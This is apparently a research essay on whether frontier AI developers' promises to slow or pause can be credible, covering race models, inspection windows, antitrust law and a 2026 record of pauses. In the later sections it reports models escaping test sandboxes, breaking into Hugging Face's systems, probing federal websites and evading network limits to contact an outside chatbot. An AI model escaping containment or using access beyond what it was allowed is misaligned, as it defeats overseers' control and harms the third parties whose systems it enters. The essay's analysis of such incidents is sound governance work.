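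A strict obligation also prevents the developer from threatening to resume racing if a rival does. The developer could keep that threat by including an exit that lets it speed up if an independent body finds that a rival has done so. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must "specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (reported in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A vague exit would be worse than none, since a developer that wanted to race could always claim that a rival had started.

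A developer can most simply combine restraint with a threat by offering to slow down if others do. Felstead quotes Anthropic as expecting that it would slow or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". A developer gives up nothing until somebody accepts the offer, so one that didn't intend to slow down would make it too. In an assurance game, the offer can still help by giving rivals more confidence.

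Conditional offers can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to go first. In the game above, when the chance of disaster is 20 percent, a developer that holds back while its rival builds gets 0.8 less than if it had built. If the developers could divide the slowdown into eight steps that each carried an equal share of this loss, each step would put only 0.1 at risk before the other developer had to respond. Askell and colleagues call this "low exposure". Low exposure requires each developer to see the other's steps soon after they happen.

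### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their pacing model as a deployment lag $L$, the time between building a capability and rivals being able to see it. A developer that secretly races builds up a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival notices, where $g$ is the speed of pacing. The rival then races too, but the lead never closes because both are now moving at full speed.

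At low hazards, pacing fails at any lag. At high hazards it holds at any lag. At intermediate hazards, it holds only if the lag is no longer than a critical length. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$, cheating is worth

$$\frac{1}{a} - \left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}\right)e^{-aL}, \qquad a = r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta g, \quad b = r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta$$

The discount rate $r$ and the profit effects $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those of the pacing model. With the inputs used earlier and a hazard of 0.9, the expression equals $0.4167 - 0.0718\,e^{-2.4L}$. This is the same as the expression for a rival that might not react, with $e^{-2.4L}$ in place of $\rho$, so a rival that reacts after a delay $L$ is as weak a deterrent as one that reacts with probability $e^{-2.4L}$.

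Setting the value of cheating equal to the 0.4 that pacing is worth gives the critical lag. If one unit of time is ten years, as before, the results are:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Cheater's lead at that lag, in full-speed work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.55 | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.7 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 6 years | 3 years |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

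With these inputs, a lag of a few months breaks pacing only if the hazard is barely high enough for pacing. But the example describes a slow industry. If every rate were ten times as fast, the three critical lags would be about two weeks, ten weeks and seven months, and a few months of secrecy would matter much more. This version of the model also leaves out accidents during internal use, because it treats a hidden system as harmless until deployment.

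Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting evaluators work inside the company. If only one developer does this, its rivals can see that it is not cheating, but it still cannot see what they are doing, so they are as tempted to cheat as before. Pacing holds at intermediate hazards only if both developers' secrets are short-lived.

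### Why the time to respond shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan shows that a pause becomes harder to maintain over time even if everyone keeps it. In the model, two countries stop capability research but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader and has less computing power. If it secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, rather than six, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes.

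Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later runs faster, even though the visible gap has not changed. A project started one year into the pause takes 8.6 months to catch up, and one started two years in takes 5.7 months. If inspectors needed ten months to find a secret project, they would find one started at the beginning of the pause in time, but not one started a year later.

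Gan then asks how much inspection the countries would be willing to pay for. Each gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from a joint race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer in time. If inspectors find a secret project at a rate of $m$ a month and the leader has $w$ months to respond, cheating is worth

$$1.0 + 2.2\,e^{-mw}$$

This is no more than 2.5 if $mw$ is at least 0.383, where $m$ is the monthly inspection rate and $w$ is the number of months available to respond. With 12 months to respond, a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time is enough. As $w$ shrinks, inspections have to become more frequent. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, but inspections reduce each country's payoff by $27m$, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056 per month. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 6.9 months, and the window stays that long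 until month 18.9.

The agreement lasts until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, and cannot start if they cost twice as much. With a two-month delay in restarting, it ends in month 10.9. An agreement that also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research lasts until month 25.5, because a safer joint pause is worth more. Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts.

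The leader must also be willing to restart when it catches a rival cheating. In Gan's example, a leader that restarts regains 1.2 in strategic value and loses $0.6 + 0.2Y$, where $Y$ is what survival is worth to the country apart from any share of control. The threat to restart is believable when $Y$ is 1, but when $Y$ is above 3 the leader would rather let the cheat win than join a more dangerous race. A player that cares more about survival is therefore easier to exploit, unless it can hand the decision to restart to someone else.

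Greater danger also makes the leader's threat to restart the race less credible. In Gan's riskier scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would not restart during the first six months. After that, safety research has lowered the risk enough for the threat to work. Inspection costs then end the agreement in month 10.4.

### What carries over to companies

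The shrinking window applies to companies as well, because a paused company that keeps buying chips can restart faster every month. This makes its threat to resume more convincing but its promise to stay slow less convincing. The window would stop shrinking if the pause also stopped the growth of computing power.

The time to respond is probably shorter for companies, because the leading American developers are so close to each other. Gan tries several versions in which the rivals are more alike:

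| Rivals | Time to respond at the start | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, with less computing power | 12 months | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power | 4.4 months | Never |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | 12.4 |
| Level, and a 9-month lead is decisive | 9 months | 5.7 |
| Level, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6 months | Never |

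When rivals are level, the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to settle the contest. Companies may have an advantage over states here, because a six-month lead over a rival army could be decisive, while the same lead in a software market often is not. Inspecting a company under the same government should also be cheaper than inspecting a foreign power. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement in the second row could start. But Gan's game has only two players, and a pact between two companies does not bind a third.

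### Competition law

A developer that wants its rivals to match its restraint also has to avoid making an illegal agreement with them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output. Even if it weighed the benefits and harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

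A developer that pauses alone is legally safe because it has agreed to nothing. Commitments, notices to the other parties, verification and penalties for cheating make a joint pause more believable, but they also increase the legal risk because they help to prove that an agreement exists.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In the mildest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, and Felstead sees little legal risk in this version. In the second, developers agree collectively to pause, which carries the most legal risk. In the third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend legally, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. In the fourth, the law requires the pause.

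On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow their progress (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely on public statements and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Dario Amodei's essay on pacing as the offer and Sam Altman's reply as an acceptance. They also argue that the companies knew the legal risk, citing Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding by itself to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

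If courts accept this argument, it will be hardest on conditional offers. A public promise to slow down if others do is one of the few things a developer can say to move an assurance game towards restraint, but the plaintiffs treat such a promise as half of a contract. A developer would probably run less risk by publishing its own limits and letting its rivals draw their own conclusions. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the prospect of years in court can discourage useful cooperation even before any ruling.

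AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could protect the leading companies' profits whether or not it made anyone safer.

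Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Several instead wanted the competition agencies to issue guidance, or to quickly answer companies that ask in advance whether a plan is legal. One suggested that a standard-setting body could handle safety concerns under existing law. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition.

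Antitrust guidance would help with shared testing and research more than with a pause. In Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the agencies confirm they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research. For a pause, the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at certain capabilities, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a statute would also replace one developer's promise with a common rule, but Felstead considers it unlikely in the near term.

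## How developers' promises of restraint have held up

Since 2018, AI developers have promised restraint in a charter, safety policies, essays and an agreement at the White House. As the previous section showed, rivals have reason to believe a promise if they can see whether the developer keeps it and breaking it would hurt the developer. The promise also has to outlast changes in the developer's leadership and fortunes. The few race-model figures below illustrate mechanisms and are not estimates of real risk.

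### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

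If OpenAI kept this promise in full, it could do a lot of good. In the extension of the basic model, with two teams at capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, the chance of disaster fell from 90 percent to zero when the runner-up stopped competing. With a third team at 0.85, it fell by only 5 percentage points. But OpenAI also promised to help the leader. If that help raised the leader's capability to 1.1, the leader would be 0.25 ahead of the third team, and the chance of disaster would fall to 75 percent.

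Rivals can read the clause, but they cannot tell when OpenAI would act on it, because OpenAI alone judges whether a project is careful enough and how close it is to finishing. Bengio complains that each American company believes only it will deploy AI morally. If he is right, no rival will qualify. The clause also depends on there being a clear leader. When several developers are a few months apart, each may have a better-than-even chance of finishing within two years, with no obvious one to help.

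OpenAI has never announced that a project met the condition, so it has not had to give up anything to keep the promise. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. That made Anthropic the kind of rival the clause describes, and the two companies have competed ever since.

### Pause promises in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will need once a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later versions changed the promise to hold back, or what the developer may do if a rival is less careful:

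| Developer and version | Promise to hold back | What changes if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause the training of stronger models if safeguards lag behind | Loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Stop developing a model whose risk stays critical despite safeguards | Nothing |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Much as before | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones and endangers the world |
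| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Release a model with critical capabilities only after an internal body approves the safety case | Adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development at the critical level until it has defined adequate safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
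| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay if it has a significant lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | The promise lapses without the lead |

A clause that makes a promise depend on what rivals do can strengthen it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to resume racing helps keep a rival slow. But that threat works because both developers can see each other's speed, whereas the developer that wrote the clause decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI did promise to confirm that the risks had really changed before making any adjustment, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic promised to admit the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate.

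Anthropic justified its 2024 clause by reasoning that once another developer had created the danger, Anthropic's own contribution would be small. This is a good argument about misuse, since a second public model that helps attackers build a weapon adds little if one already does. But it is a poor argument about loss of control, because each developer's training runs can go wrong separately. In Gan's three-developer race, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 61 percent when one developer nearly stops and the others carry on.

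The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ended the company's promise to hold back alone whenever its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were pressing ahead. The original promise had lasted about two and a half years, and Anthropic had never announced a halt to training under it. The remaining commitment depends on Anthropic being ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives that condition some support, because in it only the leader can lower the danger by slowing down. But rivals will find it hard to predict whether Anthropic will hold back, because that depends on Anthropic's private view of its own lead.

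OpenAI's framework has come closest to slowing a developer. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had critical hacking abilities, and slowed its development (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days later, the company was reacting to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as well as to the framework's threshold. During tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models had escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

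The slowdown was visible because OpenAI disclosed it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, which is the best use of a pause in Gan's models. The slowdown did not last long, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same line, in mid-November.

### OpenAI's September pause

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

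More recently, on September 20, an agent in a test environment got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes. The company paused training, evaluation and any use of the models with tools. It said it would not restart the training run involved, but would begin a new one with more work on alignment. ChatGPT and the paid API kept running, so OpenAI lost research time but kept its revenue.

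It is unclear how long the pause lasted. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), an article on Le Recul, a small French site that checks AI companies' claims, reports that OpenAI set no date for resuming. It also reports that four days into the pause, OpenAI released a new model that it rated critical for hacking. If so, the pause applied to OpenAI's research but not its product launches, and the critical rating did not prevent the model's release. A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym guessed that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about six weeks. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that at least some work on OpenAI's strongest models had resumed by mid-November.

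OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The pause is still better evidence of restraint than the charter clause, because OpenAI gave up something its rivals were free to use.

### Statements that bound nobody to a speed

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government for tools to slow AI research, but made no promises of their own. Some of them attached conditions. Shengjia Zhao wrote that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the tools built before anyone needs them. Signing was a smaller sacrifice than Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, but it showed the companies' leaders that many of their own staff would accept a slower pace. The leaders' public position soon moved in the same direction.

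In September, OpenAI's Pachocki said that developers might have to slow down as AI automates more research and becomes harder to monitor, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026). Two days later, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). By September 14 he was also publicly answering calls for pacing. He backed independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

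Altman's offer to staff is conditional, so it requires no sacrifice until others accept. It makes the race more like an assurance game only if rivals believe he means it.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, only one of which bound Anthropic. He committed the company to embedded evaluators, wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. By November, he reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is one of the few promises that a developer made alone and then visibly began to keep. It may also have prompted a response, because Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. However, the accord followed within weeks, and he does not show that his essay led to the inclusion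 of those steps.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on September 29, accepting four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and has no terms on how fast they may develop AI. In his model, this leaves the incentive to race unchanged. No signatory has promised to slow down and fall behind, so none has reason to expect the others to do so.

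The audits may help later, because any limit on speed would need inspectors who can see how developers use their computing power, and adding a limit to an existing inspection system is easier than starting both at once. But the U.S. government, which hosted the accord, did not want such a limit. A few days before the signing, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

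In October, OpenAI said that pacing would need developers to act collectively and governments to change incentives and help with monitoring. OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would soon publish concrete proposals. Its November 30 publication still contained no speed limit.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. He said the company had raised its own standards and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait on using new models for capabilities research and moved researchers from capabilities to safety work.

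Outsiders have trouble telling a delayed training run from a gap in the schedule. A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on the next stage of their training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company used the delay as cover. The embedded evaluators can see the company's plans, so they are better placed to answer, but only if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

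The effect on dangerous capabilities seems small. Lifland reports a median delay of 2 to 3 days, which is plausible because a developer can use the six weeks to improve its methods and its existing models.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided that Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland projects that if it applied throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is not much longer, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

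Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four extra months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but his figure is about Anthropic's position, while Lifland's is about when AI becomes dangerous. A company three months ahead would give up half its lead if its next model came out six weeks late.

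The two figures also affect what rivals can learn from the delay. A company that only pretended to be cautious would be unlikely to copy a delay that erased half its lead, but it could easily copy one that set it back a few days. Rivals therefore cannot tell whether the delay is good evidence of caution without knowing how much of Anthropic's progress depended on the postponed model.

The steps may have been meant to persuade lawmakers rather than rivals. Amodei announced them in an essay that proposes legislation and called them a demonstration of Anthropic's belief in its principles. Lawmakers are easier to persuade than competitors because they lose nothing by believing a company that is bluffing about its speed.

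Amodei also wrote that he considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Like OpenAI's charter clause, this depends on a belief that outsiders cannot check. The belief may also be slow to change. The commenter who praised Anthropic's other measures imagined a company that expects an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it moves quickly and 60 percent if a rival does. Such a company would consider stopping alone worse than continuing, even though it sees a 20 percent chance that continuing ends badly.

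### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI gave the best-documented reply to Anthropic's delay. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that each developer prove its safeguards before it passes a threshold. Altman added on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to the same.

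Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. They did propose a measure, called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of words in a test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives every correct word a quarter has a perplexity of 4, so a lower score is better. Inspectors with access to a model could recompute its score, which makes it easier to verify than a developer's opinion of its own lead. But later training and better tools can make a model much more capable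 without improving its score, so a developer could stay within the limit and still pull ahead.

OpenAI's essay was not simply a reply to Amodei. Pachocki had proposed the same measure the week before and published OpenAI's scores on it. Essays also cost much less than delays. The record of what the two companies actually did in 2026 looks like this:

| When | Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
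|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Halted development of its models | Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems |
| Summer | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, and paused inessential training | Its models had escaped from test environments in three cases |
| August | OpenAI | Slowed Astra | Possible critical hacking abilities, and the Hugging Face incident |
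| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models | Its agents had escaped again |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed its next pretraining run | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

OpenAI halted work twice before Anthropic delayed anything for a reason other than an incident, and OpenAI's first halt came before Amodei's September essay. If either company was following the other, Anthropic is at least as likely to have been following OpenAI as the reverse. But each company's steps before November came after its own models had escaped control, so a shared cause explains the pattern about as well as imitation does.

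The best evidence that other developers follow Anthropic's example would be a slowdown by one that had no such incident. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain rival follows Anthropic, and that a follower would slow down 80 percent of the time. If the rival has just had an embarrassing escape, it might slow down 60 percent of the time even if it follows nobody, so its slowdown raises the observer's estimate only to 25 percent. If it has had no incident and would otherwise slow down only 5 percent of the time, the estimate rises to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, and why an unprompted delay at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would be strong evidence. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the accord, which did not require them to slow down.

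Copying a specific measure would also suggest that one company was following another. An escape gives a company reason to tighten its test environments, but not to wait exactly 14 days before using a new model for research. OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own safeguards, not on anything Anthropic did, which suggests it was acting for its own reasons. A follower in Fudenberg and Koh's sense would stay slow until its rival sped up, then speed up too.

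Companies' public explanations are weaker evidence than usual, because the September class action gives every developer a reason to describe a slowdown as its own decision. The plaintiffs treat Altman's public support for Amodei's essay as the acceptance of an illegal offer. If the case proceeds, the court could order the companies to hand over internal messages, which would show whether executives discussed a rival's pause before they agreed to their own.

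Some evidence suggests that rivals copy practices through the hiring process Amodei describes, though it comes from Amodei himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the mechanism plausible but suspects that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much it matters. He also points out that Anthropic's lead pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If a company copies both Anthropic's safety measures and its speed, risk could rise or fall.

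Evidence that rivals sped up in response to a pause would be harder to find, because no developer has reason to announce that it is exploiting a competitor's caution. The evidence would have to come from what rivals do during the pause, such as when they start training runs, how many chips they rent and whether they bring forward a release.
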